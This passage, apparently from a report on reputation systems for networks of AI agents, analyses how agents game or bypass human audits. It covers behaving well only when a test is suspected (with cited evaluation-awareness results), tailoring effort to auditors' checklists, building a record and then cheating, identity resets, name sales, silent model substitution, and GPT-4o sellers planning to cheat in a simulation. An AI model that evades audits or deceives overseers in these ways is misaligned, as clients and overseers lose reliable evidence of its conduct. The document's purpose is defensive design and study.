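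An expert can say how debtors will probably react to a debt-collection letter or whether it breaks the law, but has no special authority over whether it is too harsh, which depends on how much distress is acceptable to recover $500. Nakamura and colleagues' argument against giving human judgment precedence applies mainly to accuracy. Even if a model could predict everyone's opinion perfectly, its predictions would not determine whose opinion should count.

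AI raters also seem to match human ratings less closely on such questions. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the best AI judge agreed with people about task quality as closely as people agreed with one another, but it fell well short on two scales that were more subjective.

Many ratings mix the two kinds of question, so a network should ask them separately. For the debt-collection agent, auditors could check whether each debt was real, the amount was correct and the letter was lawful. Lenders and debtors could then rate its conduct. The network could publish both groups' scores, because if lenders gave the agent 90 and debtors gave it 20, the average of 55 would describe neither group's view.

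## How agents satisfy or avoid an anchor without deserving trust

Even careful and representative auditors can give a good score to an agent that doesn't deserve it. An agent games an anchor when it passes the human check without having the quality the check is meant to measure. The translation agent, for example, might work carefully only on jobs it expects people to audit. Persuading auditors is also gaming, as is doing good work in order to vouch for an accomplice. An agent bypasses an anchor when it gains work or influence that the human check never reaches, such as by dropping a name with bad audits and registering a new one. An agent can use fake identities to game an anchor or to bypass it.

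A better check helps against gaming but doesn't stop agents from bypassing it. To counter bypass, the network has to apply the check to more work or penalize agents for avoiding it.

### Behaving well only when audited

Suppose an agent's translations pass human review 95% of the time when it works carefully and 60% when it cuts corners. It is careful only when it suspects an audit, which happens on 45% of audited jobs and 10% of ordinary ones. Its audited work then passes about 76% of the time, and its ordinary work about 64%. The score is too high by

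(careful pass rate − careless pass rate) × (share of audits suspected − share of ordinary jobs suspected)

or 35 × 0.35 ≈ 12 percentage points. More audits of the same kind would only measure the wrong number more precisely.

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts by the internal activity of each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

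Reading an agent's reasoning isn't a reliable way to tell whether it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Recognising a test doesn't always change an agent's behaviour; some cited studies found an effect and others found little, so operators have to test their own agents.

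As with ratings, the best protection is to choose which work to audit only after the agent has delivered it and the network has locked that version. But auditors then have to read real clients' documents, which some clients won't allow, and a bad translation may already have done harm by the time anyone finds it.

The network still needs some planted jobs with known answers, for instance to detect drift. An operator can adapt these from old jobs and send them through normal client accounts at normal times. This takes work, and the jobs become recognisable if agents share logs. The operator can check whether an agent recognises planted jobs by comparing its pass rate on them with its pass rate on randomly chosen real jobs of the same kind. Detecting the 12-point difference in the example would take about 220 audits of each, or 73 hours of human work.

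### Working for the auditor's checklist

An agent can treat every job the same way and still put effort only into the parts auditors check. If auditors have ten minutes for a translated 40-page contract, they may read the opening pages and skip the tables at the end. An agent that translates the opening well and the tables badly gets the same score as one that translates everything well. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents can similarly tailor themselves to known tests without being competent. They suggest generating new test tasks and assigning verifiers at random.

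An auditor has to read the whole contract to find that page 2 and page 38 translate the same legal term differently, because checking random pages won't reveal it. Suppose the operator replaces 50 of its 200 ten-minute audits with eight hour-long audits, which take about the same total time. The margin of error on the ordinary score grows from ±0.05 to about ±0.06. The eight hour-long audits have a 94% chance of exposing an agent that neglects the tables in 30% of its jobs, but only a 34% chance if it neglects them in 5%.

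Some hidden faults appear later, as when a court rejects a badly translated contract. The network could hold back part of the payment until such faults have had time to show up, but honest agents would also have to wait for their money.

### Building a record in order to cheat

An agent may work honestly on small jobs until its record wins it a job worth cheating on. To see when this pays, let

- π be the agent's monthly profit from honest work
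- δ be the value today of a dollar earned next month
- G be the one-time gain from cheating
- κ be the cost of a new identity
- T be the number of months, including the month of the fraud, before the agent earns π again.

Staying honest is worth π + δπ + δ²π + …, which equals π / (1 − δ). Cheating brings in G − κ now and the same monthly profit after T months, which is worth δᵀπ / (1 − δ) today. Honesty therefore pays at least as well if

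G ≤ κ + π(1 − δᵀ) / (1 − δ)

With a monthly profit of $100 and a new identity that costs $3, the limits are:

| Situation | Largest gain for which honesty still pays |
|---|---|
| The agent can never return (δ = 0.99) | About $10,000 |
| It needs 12 months to recover (δ = 0.99) | $1,139 |
| It needs one month to recover (δ = 0.99) | $103 |
| It needs 12 months, but its owner will probably leave the market soon (δ = 0.5) | $203 |

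The third row may be the most realistic for AI agents. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) points out that an agent can automate small transactions and build a record in hours. The last row describes a familiar problem among people. On eBay, negative feedback about sellers rises by 44% before they leave, according to research cited in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026).

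A better reputation doesn't necessarily make an agent safer, because it raises both what the agent could gain by stealing and what it would lose. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation attracts business that it can either serve or steal from. Suppose the agent handles $2,000 of clients' money a month, earns a 5% fee and could take all of the money. If it then needed 12 months to recover, it would gain $2,000 by stealing and lose $1,139. Doubling its business would double the gain and nearly all of the loss.

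An agent gains less from cheating if it forfeits a deposit when it cheats. In this example, a deposit of about 43% of the money it handles is enough to deter cheating. But the agent can't use the deposit for anything else. If this costs it 2% of the deposit each month, honest work becomes less profitable and the required deposit rises to about 56%. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on deposits to offset this cost.

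Lei and colleagues tested a similar remedy in a simulated market where GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. Sellers earned $6 for passing off a poor product as a good one and $4 for honestly selling a good one. In markets with only ratings, the researchers asked sellers about their plans before they acted. All planned to cheat near the end, 63.4% planned to return under a new identity, and 23.2% planned to exploit differences in value between sales.

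The researchers then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. Buyers could challenge a false claim for $1. Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and both sellers and buyers did better. During a simulated price war, however, the deposits barely reduced counterfeit sales, from 9.8 to 8.0. These are averages over only five runs with one older model. The buyers also learned the true quality after every purchase, unlike a client who can't read the translation.

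**Separate records.** Chishti and colleagues' AgentReputation limits which past work counts towards a new job. Each finished task adds an entry listing the agent, the task, the checking method, the result, the strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. The system ranks automated tests as stronger than software that inspects code without running it, and adversarial review by experts as stronger than both.

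When the system assesses an agent for a security audit, as in the earlier example, it counts only past audits and gives more weight to stronger and more recent checks. If an agent has done 500 debugging tasks but only ten security tasks, and only scanners checked those ten, the system can reject it for an important audit or demand a larger deposit. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, keeping a separate score for each field undid the damage from agents that switched fields to cheat.

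The ranking doesn't determine how many scanner checks equal one expert review. If an expert review counts ten times as much, an agent with 30 expert reviews at 85% and 500 perfect scanner results scores 94%, because the scanner results still have more total weight. It is safer to ignore every check below the level that the job requires, but this leaves much less evidence. An agent with 200 tasks, spread evenly over eight types of work and three levels of checking, has only about eight tasks for each combination of type and level.

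Separate records also don't stop an agent from doing thirty small security audits well and then cheating on a $10 million contract. The network could cap each job at five times the value of the largest job that people have checked. An agent that starts with a $20 job would then need nine increases in its cap before it could bid for the $10 million contract, which would delay honest agents too.

### What Cairn detected without people

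Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, tested several of these behaviours on Cairn, their reputation platform. Agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and rate it from 0 to 1 afterwards. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5, and a few ratings move it only slightly; a single 0 lowers it to 0.458. Ratings lose half their weight every three days.

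The researchers ran 100 versions of a simulation with honest agents and five other kinds:

| Agent | Its work | Its ratings of others |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Sometimes wrong | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | Correct only for its own group | 1 for its group, 0 for everyone else |
| Camouflaged | Correct at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

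Cairn caught 95% of the camouflaged agents within the simulated period. Once caught, they received little work, so the evidence against them faded. They then returned to circulation, and Cairn had to catch them again.

How well Cairn caught liars depended on how agents chose partners. Chard and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 if a system catches every dishonest agent and accuses no honest ones. Cairn's F1 score was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to reputation scores. It fell to 0.07 when they hired only partners above a fixed reputation score, because agents without work receive no new ratings. The network could then no longer identify bad agents, though this doesn't mean that clients hired more of them. To keep learning about low-rated agents, a network has to give them some work, preferably small jobs that people check.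 This takes up human time on agents that may well be bad.

Slander had little effect while most raters were honest. As the slanderers approached half of all raters, Cairn began to flag nearly all the honest agents. Detection of colluders also collapsed once they were no longer a minority.

The short half-life has the same drawback as a short recovery time in the inequality. By Cairn's formula, twenty ratings of 0 lower a new agent's score to about 0.10. If nobody rates it for twelve days, its score rises to 0.44, close to an unrated agent's score. A network could keep human-confirmed frauds on record for much longer. But an agent that has fixed an honest fault would also keep the mark against it, and its owner would have more reason to start again under a new name.

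Chard and colleagues describe no human anchor. The simulated honest raters always knew whether an answer was right, so the tests show how Cairn handles lies, not mistakes that honest raters share. In a field test, a Gemma model rated comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A Claude model re-rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings correlated at 0.85 with the Gemma model's, but no people rated the comments.

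### Starting again under a new name

Ratings can't deter an agent that can escape them without penalty. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this in a game where players meet a random partner each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing.

When players can't change their names, others can punish a cheat in the next round, so players do better by cooperating. When players can freely take new names, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The network then has to treat newcomers worse than established players, even though most have done nothing wrong. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. When an established player cheats, the newcomer gets 2 points less than from mutual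 cooperation and the established player gets 1 more, so their combined score is 1 point lower.

They proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large network where players occasionally make mistakes. If a share α of the players leaves in each round and newcomers replace them, the best achievable average is

1 − α / (2 − α)

points per round, compared with 1 point under full cooperation. With a turnover of 10%, free names cost the network about 5% of the benefits of cooperation. With a turnover of 20%, they cost 11%.

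An entry fee is an alternative to dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich fraudster may exclude an honest newcomer with little money. Friedman and Resnick also propose identifiers that each participant can obtain only once. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying and certifies the identifier without seeing it, so nobody learns which participant it belongs to. Participants can still use replaceable names, but others will distrust those who do. Everyone must depend on the intermediary to refuse second applications.

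In a network of AI agents, the operator would have to hold the identifier, because an operator can copy an agent very easily. One bad agent would then damage the reputation of its operator's other agents. This would give the operator a reason to check its agents, but it would also make experiments riskier.

### The same name with a different agent behind it

An owner can also sell a good name. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that the owner can transfer, and its record stays with it. If customers can't see such sales, some bad agents will buy good names. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, proved for a model of firms that no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names.

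*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* shows that the chance to sell a good name gives owners a reason to keep up quality until they leave. The obvious remedy for such sales is to publish each one and discount the old record, but publishing them can destroy the market and, with it, this incentive. Audits may avoid this problem. In *Identity Management and Tradable Reputation*, Xu, Chen and Whinston found that random audits can make reputations reliable even when people trade them, if agents receive no payment for work that fails. More frequent audits and harsher treatment of bad ratings can substitute for each other.

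An operator can change the model behind a name without selling the name. *KBF* (2026) notes that the price gap between expensive and budget models gives providers a reason to silently substitute the budget one. An operator may do this for only some of its jobs. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls partial substitution the hard and economically relevant case, because it saves money while leaving most answers unchanged.

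An auditor can send the same questions to the agent and to a trusted copy of the model it claims to use, then compare the answers. In simulations, KBF's method detected 95% of cases where a provider swapped in a different model on as few as 15% of requests. Such tests can also flag honest operators. API-TAIL's target is a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for each honest provider. At that rate, testing 1,000 honest agents could produce 100 false alarms. Having people audit 20 jobs for each flagged agent, at 10 minutes per job, would then take about 333 hours.

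These tests cover the model but not the agent's instructions, tools or memory. Hu and colleagues describe a stricter remedy called configuration binding, which cryptographically ties the agent's identity to all of these parts. Any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. They acknowledge that it is unclear how small a change should count. If every edit counted, an agent that stores notes after each job could never build a record, and operators would avoid fixing small faults. A compromise after a change of model is to count the old record as only, say, 20 audits, so that new evidence soon outweighs it.

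### Subcontractors and private deals

A well-rated agent may pass its work to agents that nobody has rated. Hu and colleagues point out that one identity can hide a system of agents running different models. Suppose the translation agent passes half its jobs to an unrated subcontractor. The translation agent's own work passes human review 90% of the time, and the subcontractor's passes 50% of the time. Random audits of what clients receive will correctly show a 70% pass rate, whoever did the work. The network can therefore hold the hired agent responsible for everything it delivers.

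This doesn't control who sees the client's documents, and it lets a banned agent keep earning money through a reputable one. The network could require agents to name their subcontractors and hire only rated ones. But naming them can reveal business relationships that an honest agent wants to keep private, and the rule would exclude new specialists. It would also be hard to enforce, since the finished translation may not show who wrote it.

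Agents can also use the registry to find each other and then deal privately. Those jobs are never audited and can't lead to bad ratings. If the registry charges 5%, two agents save $5 on a $100 job by dealing privately. Even if the registry refunds clients for failed work, the refund is worth only about $1 to the client when 1% of jobs fail, so the agents still come out ahead. The registry can charge less or offer more, for example by settling disputes, but either would leave it with less money for audits.

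The people who employ an agent can instead allow it to pay only registered partners. This would close the gap for payments they control, but the agent would lose access to good partners outside the registry. The registry would also gain power over prices and rules, because agents could no longer leave it.

### What reputation presupposes

Hu and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. Human reputation works because a person has one body, remembers past punishment and can't easily become someone else. An AI agent is a collection of replaceable parts, its character can change with its instructions, its memory is separate from its model, and anyone with access can copy it. They list eight conditions for reputation to work, and a network can supply at least a partial substitute for each:

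| Condition | Why an AI agent may not meet it | Possible substitute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Its parts can change under the same name | Configuration binding | Slower updates |
| Consistent behaviour | New instructions or a long conversation can change it | New audits after changes | Human time |
| Repeated dealings | The operator can replace it between jobs | Rate the operator too | Good agents share the blame for bad ones |
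| Memory | Its model doesn't learn from each job, and the operator can erase its notes | Keep the record outside the agent | Less privacy for clients |
| Observable behaviour | It may behave differently when it suspects a test | Choose audits after delivery | Harm may come first |
| Sensitivity to penalties | A bad score may not change what it does | Take a deposit from the operator | Poorer operators can't enter |
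| Costly identity | A copy costs almost nothing | One identifier per operator | Reliance on an intermediary |
| Learning from others' penalties | It may never learn what happened to other agents | Publish penalties for operators to see | Operators react slowly |

The argument is strongest on identity, because a score attached only to a wallet address can become misleading as soon as the operator changes the agent using that address.

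The paper by Hu and colleagues is weaker where it claims that no Sybil-proof reputation rule can exist for AI agents. That claim relies on Cheng and Friedman's proof, which doesn't cover rules that start from seeds.

They also give too little weight to prediction. Clients can use a score to predict an agent's work even if the agent doesn't care about its score. If people audit 200 translations and the agent's configuration stays the same, the results help predict the quality of the next translation, just as tests of a machine help predict its performance. Deterrence requires someone with something to lose, but that can be the operator. Hu and colleagues reply that operators have less control as agents hire other agents, and that some agents may eventually have no owner at all. A network can refuse ownerless agents or require a deposit that covers the whole job, though either rule would exclude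 some useful agents.

They conclude that networks should stop relying on reputation and instead monitor agents continuously, with software that restricts or stops an agent when it breaks its declared limits. Such controls could prevent an agent from overspending or opening a forbidden file, whatever its reputation. But a client can't use them to check whether a contract has been translated correctly, because an agent can stay within all its limits and still get the meaning wrong.
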